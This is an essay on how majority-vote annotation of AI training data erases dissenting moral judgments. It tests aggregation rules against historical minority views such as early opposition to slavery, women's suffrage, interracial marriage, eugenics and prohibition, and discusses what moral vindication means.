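# Majority-Vote Annotation and Minority Moral Views That History Later Endorsed

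## How human judgments become labels, and why moral dissent is a special case

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. To build software that detects insults, for example, a company pays people to mark thousands of comments as insulting or harmless, then trains a program to match their answers. Developers use the same method to teach moral and social judgments, such as whether an action is wrong or a joke is sexist. People often disagree about these judgments, but most training methods expect one answer per example, so developers combine the answers into one label, usually by majority vote. That label doesn't record the dissenting votes. Some moral views that almost everyone now accepts, such as that slavery is wrong, were once held by only a small number of people, and majority-vote annotation at the time might well have left those views out of the labels.

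### From item to label

The people who judge examples are called annotators, and each example is an item. According to Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, researchers usually collect the items, fix the list of permitted answers, ask several people to judge each item, and then reduce those judgments to one. The annotators come from a larger group, the pool, and the few who judge a particular item form its panel. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns their judgments into one label. Researchers can also remove disagreement by training annotators more or having them talk until they agree, but Cabitza and colleagues find that majority voting is the most common choice because it is the fastest and cheapest.

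Researchers shape the labels before anyone votes, by defining the category and choosing the annotators. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, judged for sexism. They wrote guidelines that defined sexism and recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Their first trial round admitted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' answers differed markedly from the rest. After that, they required nationality, birthplace and residence all to match. They had a sound reason, since they wanted each community to judge its own comments, but the change narrowed the range of opinion before the main annotation started. Three people aged 20 to 31 then judged every comment in each dialect.

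Moral items go through the same steps. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) took short descriptions of actions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and paired them at random. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five said it was less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

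In an invented example with the same format, five annotators choose the less ethical of two actions, boiling a lobster alive or cancelling dinner with friends an hour beforehand. Four pick the cancelled dinner. The fifth picks the lobster because she thinks that the animal suffers and that its suffering matters more than the friends' annoyance. Majority vote makes "cancelling dinner" the gold label, the single answer that developers then treat as correct. A soft label would instead record the shares, 80% for the dinner and 20% for the lobster.

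In training, the model assigns a probability *p* to "cancelling dinner" and incurs a penalty that depends on the label. With the gold label, the standard penalty is −log *p*, which is lowest when the model is certain (*p* = 1). With the soft label, it is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. Training on the gold label therefore produces the same model as if the fifth annotator had voted with the others. When developers also test the model against gold labels, a model that agrees with the outvoted annotator "is counted as wrong", as Bazaid and Zubiaga put it.

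Lourie and colleagues published the vote counts next to each label, so later users can recover the dissent, but they can also ignore it. *Scruples* was later used to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Delphi's developers took about 28,000 of the action pairs and reversed the question, so that the model had to choose the more acceptable action.

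### Error or information

How much a lone dissenting vote among five annotators should count depends on why the dissenter cast it. She may have made a mistake. Annotators get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button, and collecting several judgments per item protects against these errors. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time.

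Treating disagreement as error works very well for pictures. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sorted millions of images by what they show, and accepted an image into a category only when it won "a convincing majority of the votes". For each category, they first had at least ten people judge a sample of images, and used the results to estimate how likely an image was to belong, given its votes. One yes vote with none against gave a probability of 0.85 for "cat" and 0.69 for "Burmese cat". Three yes votes raised these to 0.99 and 0.90. A separate group checked 80 finished categories and found that, on average, 99.7% of the images were right. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces a whole family of statistical models to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one hidden true label, and estimates that label together with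 each annotator's error rate, so it treats all disagreement as annotator error.

The rival reading treats disagreement as information about the item or the people judging it. Aroyo and Welty (2015) made this case early in *Truth Is a Lie*: "disagreement is not noise but signal". They had asked annotators to identify the medical relation between antibiotics and typhus in a sentence that said only that DDT was used against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. The annotators split, and their disagreement correctly indicated that the sentence was vague. Researchers now call this approach perspectivism. In its weak form, as Cabitza and colleagues define it, researchers gather many views but still end with one label. In its strong form, they keep all the views through training and testing. Criticism of the older practice has since become sharper, and Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026),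 who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as "technical noise".

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that the same dataset can contain both annotator error and real disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently around 25% of the time, so a fair number of lone votes must be slips. A single vote on one item does not show whether it is a slip or real dissent. Even Aroyo and Welty, who encourage disagreement, would mark a solitary moral reformer as low quality, because they apply that label to workers who keep disagreeing with the crowd and generally agree with nobody else.

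### The cat and the lobster

When annotators disagree about whether a picture contains a cat, there are two reasons to treat the disagreement as error. Anyone can check the answer without another vote, for instance by enlarging the picture or asking whoever took it. And mistakes mostly come from haste or poor light, which affect different annotators on different pictures, so the mistakes tend to cancel out.

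Both supports are weaker in the lobster case. A moral judgment can be checked only against more moral judgment, from other people or from argument. And if the four annotators are wrong, they are probably wrong for the same reason, because they grew up with the same customs. Adding five hundred annotators from the same pool would then make the mistaken label look more certain without correcting it.

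*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that moral disagreement is more than carelessness. Three annotators worked through the same 100 dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa, the measure of their agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.92 on whether a described person would benefit, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. Inattention is a poor explanation for so large a gap, since the same people judged the same dilemmas. These results do not show whether one action is preferable but hard to identify, or whether no action is preferable.

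Here the disagreement about annotation becomes philosophical. Someone who thinks that moral questions have right answers, and that most people are right more often than not, can keep treating a vote as a way to find them. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, doubt that this works in general, because reasonable people may fully understand a task and still disagree, in which case there is no true label to find. A developer can also avoid the issue by treating the label as a report of opinion. Lourie and colleagues do this when they say they want to predict a community's ethical judgments rather than prescribe what is ethical. A four-to-one vote is then a measurement of opinion, though a coarse one once it becomes a gold label. The difficulty returns when a user takes the moral judgments of a model trained on such labels as more than a report of opinion.

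Fleisig and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "bias" that are easily confused. An annotator whose answers are far from the group's average is statistically biased by definition, but she is not necessarily prejudiced. She may know more about the subject than the other annotators, and their average may reflect prejudice.

Moral dissent is a special case because the minority may be right and the majority wrong. Treating dissent as an error misdescribes an opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society, who had not made a slip. But he would hardly have been satisfied with the perspectivist reply that his was one valid view among several. He thought the majority was wrong, and people today agree with him. Recording his vote as a difference of perspective is better than deleting it, but it falls well short of accepting his claim that slavery was wrong.

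### Minorities of people and minorities of opinion

Most of the machine-learning literature on outvoted annotators concerns demographic minorities. For example, Fleisig and colleagues report that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) observes that perspectivist work largely reduces disagreement to a single demographic or social dimension. A minority moral view is a moral judgment that less than half of the pool holds, whoever holds it. An annotator outvoted four to one may have the same age, sex, race and schooling as the other four, in which case balancing the panel by demographic group does nothing for her view.

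Empirical research gives some reason to distinguish annotators' moral views from their demographic backgrounds. In research that Xu and Jurgens summarise, annotators' moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did. Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring a person's judgments from their group. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that demographic differences only partly explain disagreement.

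The two kinds of minority overlap, because which opinions count as minority opinions depends on who is in the pool. Opposition to slavery looks rare partly because the people whose views were recorded were seldom slaves. If someone had also polled the enslaved, it might not have been rare in some slaveholding societies.

### The back-test

*Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), a thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, helps to show what a rule for merging opinions does over long periods. It describes a telephone to Archimedes, the mathematician of ancient Syracuse, that transmits the way of thinking behind a caller's words instead of the words themselves. Archimedes hears whatever that way of thinking would produce in his own time. If a modern caller recommends votes for women because her culture regards that as wise government, he hears her recommend a virtuous tyrant. A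 clever argument does not help if she constructs it to support her own era's conclusion, because Archimedes then hears a well-constructed case for the privileges of wealthy male landowners.

Yudkowsky writes that slavery in ancient Syracuse was "thought right and proper". The policy "repeat what most people accept" leads to condemning slavery today, but would have led to supporting it there. Majority-vote annotation is a policy of this sort. If five free men of Syracuse were asked whether it is wrong to buy a captive taken in war, the gold label would presumably be "not wrong", even if one of them objected. A back-test judges a rule this way, by what it would have produced from the opinions of a past date.

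Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, show why the result matters by asking what would have followed if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed inside it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made a version of this question testable by training separate language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of those times. Other researchers can use these models to measure whether a method that learns from one century's preferences comes closer to the values of later ones. The stand-ins are imperfect because they all started as versions of Llama 3, a modern model, and so had some knowledge of later history.

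The same hindsight can spoil a back-test done on paper. A rule such as "give extra weight to whoever objects to slavery" passes easily, but only because its author built in the answer, which the chronophone would not transmit. A fair rule must be one that somebody could have stated and followed at the time, without knowing which opinions would win. Even then, no aggregation rule can recover a view that nobody on the panel held.

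Even a rule that fails the test on slavery may be the best one available. Bostrom and Yudkowsky remark that the Greeks "could not have done better by rolling dice", because most random changes to a moral code are foolish. A rule that reversed every majority label would have labelled slavery wrong in Syracuse, but it would presumably also have labelled murder acceptable. In *Common sense as a prior*, which defends giving weight to what a broad range of trustworthy people believe, Nick Beckstead argues that evidence that common opinion is often wrong is no reason to trust another source more, unless that source is wrong less often. The case of slavery proves that ancient majorities could be terribly mistaken, but not that ancient dissenters as a whole, including the cranks and zealots, were mistaken less often.

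As a working definition, a vindicated view is a minority moral view that later won broad and lasting acceptance. Opposition to slavery is the plainest example. Whether such a view was also correct is a separate question, and what vindication should mean is in dispute. Majority voting removes nearly all dissent from the gold label, good and bad alike, so it is bound to remove vindicated views. The open questions are how much of the loss happens at each step between a person's judgment and the trained model, and whether any other rule would have kept the views that lasted without also keeping a great many that deserved to disappear.

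## Historical minority views on which the rules can be tested

A back-test needs opinions from a past date, and five facts about each opinion matter for annotation. The first is what share of people held it, which determines how often a panel of three or five would have included one of them. The second is who could have been asked, since the annotators would have come from that group. The third is whether people voiced the opinion, because a view kept private would have produced no dissenting vote. The fourth is their reasons for holding it, which matter because some methods collect annotators' explanations or let annotators argue with each other. The fifth is how long the opinion took to gain acceptance, because a dataset would have carried a label that later opinion rejected for that long.

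The vindicated views concern slavery, votes for women, interracial marriage and same-sex relations. A list of only successful causes would make dissenters seem right more often than they were, so it should also include causes that reformers won and then lost, such as eugenics and the prohibition of alcohol. The moral standing of farmed animals is an unresolved case.

### Slavery: a sermon of about 379

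Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, condemned slavery in one of his sermons on Ecclesiastes, in response to a verse in which a rich man counts slaves among his possessions. *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) describes this as the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery and dates it to 379. *Slavery as Foil* (Huffmaster, 2019) reports that most scholars date the sermon to about 380, while others put it a few years earlier, during Gregory's exile.

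*A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* (Pearse, 2019) reproduces several of Gregory's arguments in translation. Gregory argued that God made human beings in his own likeness and gave them authority over animals, not over each other, so a slave owner claims a power that even God does not use. He also argued that no price could be high enough, because God made human beings rulers of the earth, and whoever buys a ruler must pay for the earth as well. The contract of sale is a scrap of paper, and if worms ate it the owner would have no proof of his title. Gregory's other argument, which someone who rejected the theology could still accept, is that owner and slave breathe the same air, suffer the same pains and turn to the same dust.

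Nobody knows what share of people agreed with Gregory of Nyssa's condemnation of slavery. Hart (2001) writes in *The 'Whole Humanity'* that no other surviving ancient text, Christian, Jewish or pagan, condemns slavery so fiercely. But that compares only texts, and slaves left very few. Gregory does seem isolated among church leaders. Huffmaster notes that his brother, Basil of Caesarea, owned slaves and thought slavery benefited them, and that Augustine regarded enslavement as God's just punishment for sin.

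Even Gregory's vote would have depended on the question. He would readily have said that owning a person is wrong. But he did not call for abolition or tell his listeners to free their slaves at once, and historians cannot establish whether he owned slaves. Hart adds that nobody at the time raised the question of abolition, because an economy without slaves was almost unimaginable. Critics such as the Stoic philosopher Seneca objected to brutal owners but not to ownership itself. A fourth-century researcher collecting moral questions might therefore have written several items about beating slaves and none about owning them, which would have excluded Gregory's opinion before anyone voted.

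Nielsen writes that Gregory's contemporaries almost entirely ignored him, and that about 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and the United States followed in 1865, almost 1,500 years after the sermon.

### Slavery: the Germantown petition of 1688

On 18 April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slaveholding by their fellow Quakers. It was the first protest of its kind in the British North American colonies, according to the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, which prints the text. The signers were Garret Hendericks, Francis Daniel Pastorius and the brothers Derick and Abraham op de Graeff.

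The petitioners argued from principles their readers already accepted. Christians should treat others as they wish to be treated, and no colonist wished to be sold. The petitioners recalled how travellers at sea dreaded capture by Turkish slavers. Quakers condemned theft and adultery, yet people who bought slaves were buying stolen men, and owners who separated a wife from her husband and gave her to another man were forcing adultery on her. Pennsylvania allowed liberty of conscience and ought to allow liberty of the body too. The petitioners also asked whether Quakers, who were pacifists, would take up the sword against a slave revolt, and whether the slaves had any less right to fight for their freedom than the owners had to keep them enslaved. They called on anyone who thought Christians were free to do such things to explain why.

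Quakers governed themselves through monthly, quarterly and yearly meetings, and the petition passed through all three levels. On 30 April the monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty that we think it not Expedient for us to meddle" and sent it to the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia. On 4 June that meeting also judged it too weighty and sent it to the Yearly Meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, which decided not to take a stand for or against slavery. The petition then went to the Yearly Meeting in London, where, according to BlackPast's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery (1688)*, there is no evidence that anyone discussed it. This would be an unusual annotation result, because the majority never labelled slavery acceptable. Instead, panels passed the item to larger panels, and the last ones left it unlabelled.

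It is hard to estimate from the four signatures what share of people opposed slavery. Salem Press, a reference publisher, puts the stable core of Germantown at thirteen households, twelve of them Quaker. Four signers are a lot for a place that small, and the text is written as a statement from the whole Germantown meeting. Opposition to slavery may have been common in Germantown but rare among Quakers across the region, in which case the majority label would have depended on which group the annotators came from. Nobody counted opinion in either place or asked enslaved people for their views.

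The petition had almost no immediate effect, according to Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting*, but by 1750 at least fifteen antislavery statements had followed in the English-speaking world, nearly all of them by Quakers. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from its business, and in 1776 it made slaveholding itself a ground for expulsion. This small religious community took 88 years, and the country around it 177, to accept a conclusion that four of the community's members had drawn, in writing, from its own principles.

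### Votes for women: the division of 1867

On 20 May 1867, the House of Commons was debating a bill to give more men the vote. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of parliament, proposed removing the word "man" from one clause so that women who met the same property qualification could vote too. The House voted on whether to keep the word, and Hansard, the official record, lists 196 ayes and 73 noes. The noes were Mill's supporters, with 27% of the votes. Rix (2025), in *'The only really important public service I performed'*, gives 75 supporters because she includes Mill and Russell Gurney, the two tellers who counted the votes on their side. More than half of the House's roughly 650 members did not vote.

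This is the most exact of the figures for views from before opinion polling, but it covers only the votes of men who had been elected by men. Members mostly guessed at what women thought. Samuel Laing felt sure that nine women in ten were instinctively against the change. Edward Karslake reasoned that women must be content, since not one lady in Essex had asked him to support it. One of Mill's supporters had questioned two young ladies in the lobby, who told him they would vote for whoever gave them the best diamond earrings. Petitions were better evidence. Rix records that Mill had presented one for women's suffrage with 1,521 signatures in 1866 and that another from Manchester followed with 3,161. Petitions show that a demand exists but not how common it is, so the share of women who wanted the vote in 1867 remains unknown.

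Mill gave his reasons at length. He argued that women paid taxes and that, by an old constitutional principle, taxpayers should be represented. He said the view of politics as men's business belonged to a state of society that was passing away. Some of his opponents barely tried to answer. Laing conceded that people who shared his instinct might be unable to give a single argument for it, but said he would still trust it over Mill's logic.

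Some members also changed their positions. John Bright, a prominent Radical, was firmly against the proposal ten days before the vote, voted for it, and then voted against women's suffrage in 1876. Supporters could not tell how long they would have to wait. Henry Fawcett told the House that if the proposal failed that night, it would succeed within ten years. Women first received the parliamentary vote in 1918, after 51 years, and received it on the same terms as men in 1928, after 61.

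### Interracial marriage in the United States: from 4% to 94%

With opinion polls, the share no longer has to be guessed. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, when Gallup first asked. Approval was 20% in 1968, rose from 48% to 64% in 1997, and had reached 94% by July 2021, the latest reading. The question's wording has changed over the years, but that could not account for a rise of 90 points. Of all the views considered here, approval of interracial marriage best fits the working definition of a vindicated view.

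It also shows how an average can hide disagreement between groups. In 1968, 17% of white adults and 56% of non-white adults approved. The overall figure was 20%, which implies that non-white respondents were about a tenth of the sample or less. Unlike the House of Commons in 1867, Gallup's sample included the people most likely to hold the view, but they were too few to affect the result much. A majority vote by a panel of non-white Americans in 1968 would usually have given the answer that the country as a whole reached 29 years later.

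The Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, when about four Americans in five still did not approve of it. Dataset labels based on the law would have changed thirty years earlier than labels based on majority opinion.

The poll recorded answers without reasons, although campaigners and lawyers had been giving reasons in public for years. Its results show that acceptance did not grow only because people who disapproved died. In 1991, approval was 64% among adults under 30 and lower in every older group. In 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved. Everyone in that group had been at least 19 in 1991, so many of them must have changed their minds. A developer could detect such changes by asking the same annotators again after some years, but would need new annotators to detect change caused by one generation replacing another.

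### Same-sex relations: an unpublished essay and two polling series

In about 1785, when English courts could still hang men for sodomy, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote more than sixty manuscript pages arguing that it should be legal. Louis Crompton, who edited the text as Bentham's *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), calls it the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. Bentham answered the usual objections, arguing that sex between men did not weaken them or threaten marriage or the size of the population. He drew much of his evidence from ancient Greece and Rome, where it was common. Since he judged laws by their effect on happiness, he saw no ground for the punishment.

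Bentham didn't publish the essay, and his notes record his anxiety about expressing such views. In 1814 he returned to the subject and began what Schofield (2014) calls the first systematic defence of sexual liberty in modern European thought, but he left that in manuscript too. A historian who relied on printed books would have found no trace of his opinion, and historians still cannot say how many others held it privately. An anonymous survey might have recorded more of these opinions, and annotators today can usually answer without giving their names. But a man who could be hanged for having sex with men would have had good reason to distrust a promise of anonymity. England partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, about 182 years after Bentham wrote the essay.

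Far more people shared Bentham's view by the time pollsters asked about it, but how many depended on the question. In June 1977, 56% of Americans said that gay people should have equal job opportunities, 43% that gay relations should be legal, 27% that schools should hire gay people as elementary teachers, and 14% that gay people should be allowed to adopt (Gallup, 2019). The choice of question therefore strongly affects whether tolerance counts as a majority or a minority view.

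Question order can also affect an apparent trend. In Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights*, support for legal gay relations falls from 44% in 1985 to 32% in July 1986, but interviewers had asked about equal job opportunities first in 1985 and not in 1986. When Gallup used both versions in May 2019, 83% favoured legality after the job question and 73% without it, so some of the earlier fall may come from the questionnaire. Opinion probably hardened as well, because acceptance also fell in Britain during those early years of the AIDS crisis. The share of British respondents who saw nothing wrong in same-sex relations was 17% in 1983, according to Clery (2023) in *A liberalisation in attitudes?*, and 11% in 1987, according to PinkNews' *Two-thirds of British people think gay sex is 'not wrong at all'* (2019). A developer who checked the trend in 1987 would have seen support for the minority view falling.

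Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations reached 68% in Britain in 2017 and stood at 67% in 2022. In the United States, the share of people who call such relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62% by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to a peak of 71% and is now 65%. Each recent reading on morality rests on about 750 interviews and has a margin of error of five points (Gallup, 2026). Small yearly changes therefore mean little, but the nine-point fall in moral acceptance is probably real. Republicans account for most of the fall, and only 35% of them now call such relations acceptable. The view has won broad acceptance in both countries, but it is too early to say whether that acceptance will last in the United States.

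### Eugenics and prohibition: causes that won and then lost

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of the human population through selective breeding. Its supporters began as a minority with a programme of reform. They published their reasons extensively, and many had scientific training. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, about thirty other American states followed, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Surgeons eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. When *Fortune* magazine polled Americans in 1937, about two thirds favoured compulsory sterilisation of people the question called "mental defectives". After the Second World War, the example of Nazi Germany helped discredit eugenics, and most states had abandoned compulsory sterilisation by the end of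 the 1970s.

Eugenics therefore provides two tests with opposite lessons. A rule that amplified articulate minorities in 1900 would have amplified the eugenicists, whose share of the public then can only be guessed. By 1937 the opponents of sterilisation were the minority, and a majority vote would have removed their view, which later generations came to share. Surgeons performed many of the operations on inmates of asylums and other institutions, who were unlikely to appear in a magazine's sample.

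Support for alcohol prohibition rose and fell faster. The Prohibition Party won about 2% of the vote in the American presidential election of 1892, its best result, though many people who disliked drink must have voted for other parties. Campaigners pointed to drunken violence, ruined families and wages spent in saloons. In December 1917 the House of Representatives approved a constitutional ban on the liquor trade by 282 votes to 128 (69%). The states ratified it in January 1919 and repealed it in December 1933. Voters turned against it partly because of organised crime and the need for tax revenue in the Depression, and a person could support repeal for those reasons while still thinking drunkenness wrong. Prohibition is therefore a rejected view if the question is whether to ban alcohol, but it is less clear which view was rejected if the question is whether heavy drinking is wrong.

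The same people often campaigned for both a cause that lasted and one that failed. Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union from 1879, campaigned for both prohibition and votes for women. Nobody in the 1880s could have told which cause would last by asking who supported it, how sincere they were, or whether they had reasons.

### Farmed animals: a case without an ending

Bentham published one of his unpopular opinions in a 1789 book, arguing that what matters in our treatment of animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He still thought it acceptable to kill and eat animals, as long as people did not torment them. The philosopher Peter Singer took the argument further in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and supporters of the argument now direct it mainly against intensive farming.

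The size of this minority depends on the question asked even more than support for gay rights did in 1977. In a 2015 Gallup survey, 32% of Americans said that animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. In a 2023 Gallup survey, 4% called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. These figures can't all measure the same conviction. An annotator might agree with the general principle and still see nothing wrong in a described chicken dinner, and a dataset about everyday actions would contain more descriptions of meals like that than statements of principle.

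Animals, the most affected, cannot serve as annotators, so people have to judge on their behalf however the pool is chosen. Parliament, by contrast, could have asked women in 1867, and the Quakers could have asked slaves in 1688. Nobody can score a rule on this case, because later opinion may endorse the minority view on animals, as it did abolition, or reject it, as it did prohibition. Developers who collect moral labels today face the same uncertainty on every question still in dispute.

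### The cases side by side

Only the figures for interracial marriage, recent opinion on same-sex relations, eugenics in 1937 and farmed animals come from polls. The figures for women's suffrage and prohibition are exact vote counts, but mostly of men's votes. For Gregory, Germantown and Bentham, there are only historians' judgments from surviving documents, so any percentage used for them in a back-test is an assumption.

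The cases also differ in why a majority vote could miss the minority view. In 1958, supporters of interracial marriage gave their opinion and were outvoted. Bentham kept his opinion to himself, so it could not be counted. Many of the people with the most reason to oppose slavery or to want votes for women were never asked.

| View and date | Share who held it | Source of the figure | Who could be asked | Voiced, and with reasons? | What happened next |
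|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery is wrong (Gregory, about 379) | Unknown; one surviving text | Historians' judgment | No survey; slaves left few writings | Yes, with reasons | Abolition after more than 1,450 years |
| Slavery is wrong (Germantown, 1688) | Unknown; four signers | Signatures and historians' judgment | Quakers, not the enslaved | Yes, with reasons | Quaker ban after 88 years; US abolition after 177 |
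| Women should vote (Britain, 1867) | 27% of votes cast | Parliamentary division | Male members of parliament | Yes, with reasons | First votes after 51 years; equal terms after 61 |
| Interracial marriage is acceptable (US, 1958) | 4% | Poll | Adults, mostly white | Yes; the poll recorded no reasons | Majority after 39 years; 94% after 63 |
| Sex between men should be legal (Bentham, about 1785) | Unknown; one private manuscript | Historians' judgment | Nobody safely | Written with reasons but not published | Partly legal in England after 182 years |
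| Same-sex relations are not wrong (Britain, 1983) | 17%, then 11% in 1987 | Poll | Adults | Yes; the poll recorded no reasons | 67% after 39 years |
| Compulsory sterilisation is right (US, about 1900) | Unknown; about two thirds by 1937 | Historians' judgment, then a poll | The public, but hardly people in institutions | Yes, with reasons | Law from 1907; later rejected |
| Alcohol should be banned (US, 1892) | About 2% voted for the party; 69% of House votes in 1917 | Election and congressional counts | Mostly men | Yes, with reasons | Ratified in 1919; repealed in 1933 |
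| Farmed animals have strong moral claims (US, 2015–2023) | 32% for equal protection from harm; 4% vegetarian | Polls | People, not animals | Yes, with reasons | Unsettled |

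## What it means for a moral view to be vindicated

Approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% of Americans in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Under the working definition, the 4% were vindicated because a later majority came to agree with them. But the 96% who did not approve in 1958 were a slightly larger majority. If that many Americans could fail to see the right view then, agreement among 94% isn't enough to show that Americans were right in 2021. The definition uses majority agreement to decide who was right, although the complaint against majority-vote annotation is that majorities can be wrong.

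Because of this circularity, even a careful historian who applied the same definition in 1937 would probably have wrongly counted compulsory sterilisation as vindicated. By then, legislators in many states, the Supreme Court and most of the public had accepted a policy that only a few reformers had supported at first.

Most people think that humanity learned something when it turned against slavery. In a lecture on abolition, *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how they can know this without assuming that their current beliefs are right. Some philosophers think they can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, Charles Larmore regards stories of moral progress as instruments of "self-congratulation".

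Other philosophers begin with examples that hardly anyone disputes and build their theories from them. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* (2024) uses the condemnation of slavery and votes for women as such examples. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) report in *Moral progress* that critics accuse this approach of taking the status quo for granted. Dale Jamieson, who uses the approach, concedes that his list of clear cases may reflect the bias of his liberal culture. The list includes the abolition of slavery but also respect for animals, which is still disputed.

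### If some views were right all along

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, Gregory of Nyssa was right to condemn slavery in 379 and would have been right even if nobody had ever agreed with him. Later agreement can be evidence that a view is correct, but it doesn't make the view correct. In the same way, a second doctor's opinion is evidence about an illness. It is stronger evidence if she had a better scan, and very weak evidence if she copied the first doctor's notes. To rely on later agreement, a realist therefore has to show that later majorities had better information or less bias than earlier ones.

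The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an argument by Michael Huemer, who points to the decline of torture, war, slavery and colonial rule over recent centuries. He thinks the truth of liberal values best explains such a consistent shift. But some of the shift has other explanations, because people can become less violent without discovering anything about morality. Murder in Europe has fallen sharply since about 1450, and Sauer and colleagues cite the suggestion that this happened largely because states became better at keeping the peace.

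The history of abolition makes it harder to treat later agreement as evidence that a moral view was right. As the historian Christopher Brown discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and slaves periodically attacked it, but a lasting movement against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and its ideas then spread to the rest of the world. Agreement that spread from one movement is weaker evidence than agreement among societies that reached the same conclusion separately. A realist can answer that slavery was so profitable that its opponents seldom got a hearing. That may well be true, but then the argument depends on what kept people from seeing the truth, and the number who now agree adds little.

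A moral view may be true even if people at the time could not have arrived at it. Thomas Nagel, another realist, holds that people could always have worked out by ordinary reasoning that slavery was wrong. He thinks freedom of religion is different, because people in feudal societies lacked the modern ideas about the individual and the state that it depends on. If he is right, a back-test on religious freedom in the year 1200 would be pointless, because there would have been no supporting labels for any aggregation rule to count. The Germantown petition fits his account of slavery well, because its signers argued mostly from principles that their neighbours already professed.

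Oshatz (2008) describes moderate antislavery Protestants in the United States who could not make a case against slavery from the letter of the Bible. They argued that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times but had since become a sin. Someone who holds that theory can agree with Gregory's conclusion today and still think he was mistaken in 379. A later majority vindicates an earlier dissenter only if it judges that the practice was already wrong in the dissenter's time.

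### Judging how opinion changed

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes to examine how a moral change came about instead of asking whether the new view is correct. She argues that when a society changes its norms through learning, that is a reason to think the result is progress. The two ways of learning she names are reducing biases and carrying out "experiments in living", which means adopting a norm and finding out what life under it is like. Similarly, an observer of a trial can tell that the court refused to hear the defence without knowing whether the defendant was guilty.

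Anderson's main example, in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), is what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where people had to settle what free labour would mean in practice. She argues that the freed people disputed the terms and gained more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and that their participation partly corrected racist beliefs about them. These abolitionists had been right about slavery but partly wrong about freedom, so a dissenting minority can deserve vindication on one item and still be wrong on another.

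Under Philip Kitcher's more idealised test, a change to a practice is justified if everyone the practice affects would endorse it in a conversation where all of them were fully informed and sympathetic to one another. Women would have been part of such a conversation in 1867 and could have corrected the members of parliament who guessed at what they wanted. But nobody has ever held such a conversation, and people who try to predict its result are likely to predict that everyone would end up agreeing with them.

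In *What Is Moral Progress?*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count a change as moral progress in the fullest sense only if it improved people's moral capacities or came about because people used them. A country that is better off because its tyrant died of cancer has not made progress in this sense. They also recognise "proper demoralization", in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong. Sauer and colleagues list interracial marriage as an example. But calling a change "proper" raises the original question again, because somebody has to decide which condemnations were mistaken.

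These tests can distinguish abolition from eugenics without relying on the views of later generations. Eugenic sterilisation was suspect even in 1937, when most of the public supported it, because the objections of the people sterilised in asylums had little influence on the law. Prohibition is a harder case. Its campaigners spoke about the real suffering of drunkards' families, and the ban then became an experiment in living whose results voters disliked. Both its adoption and its repeal could count as learning, so a good process evidently doesn't guarantee the right answer the first time.

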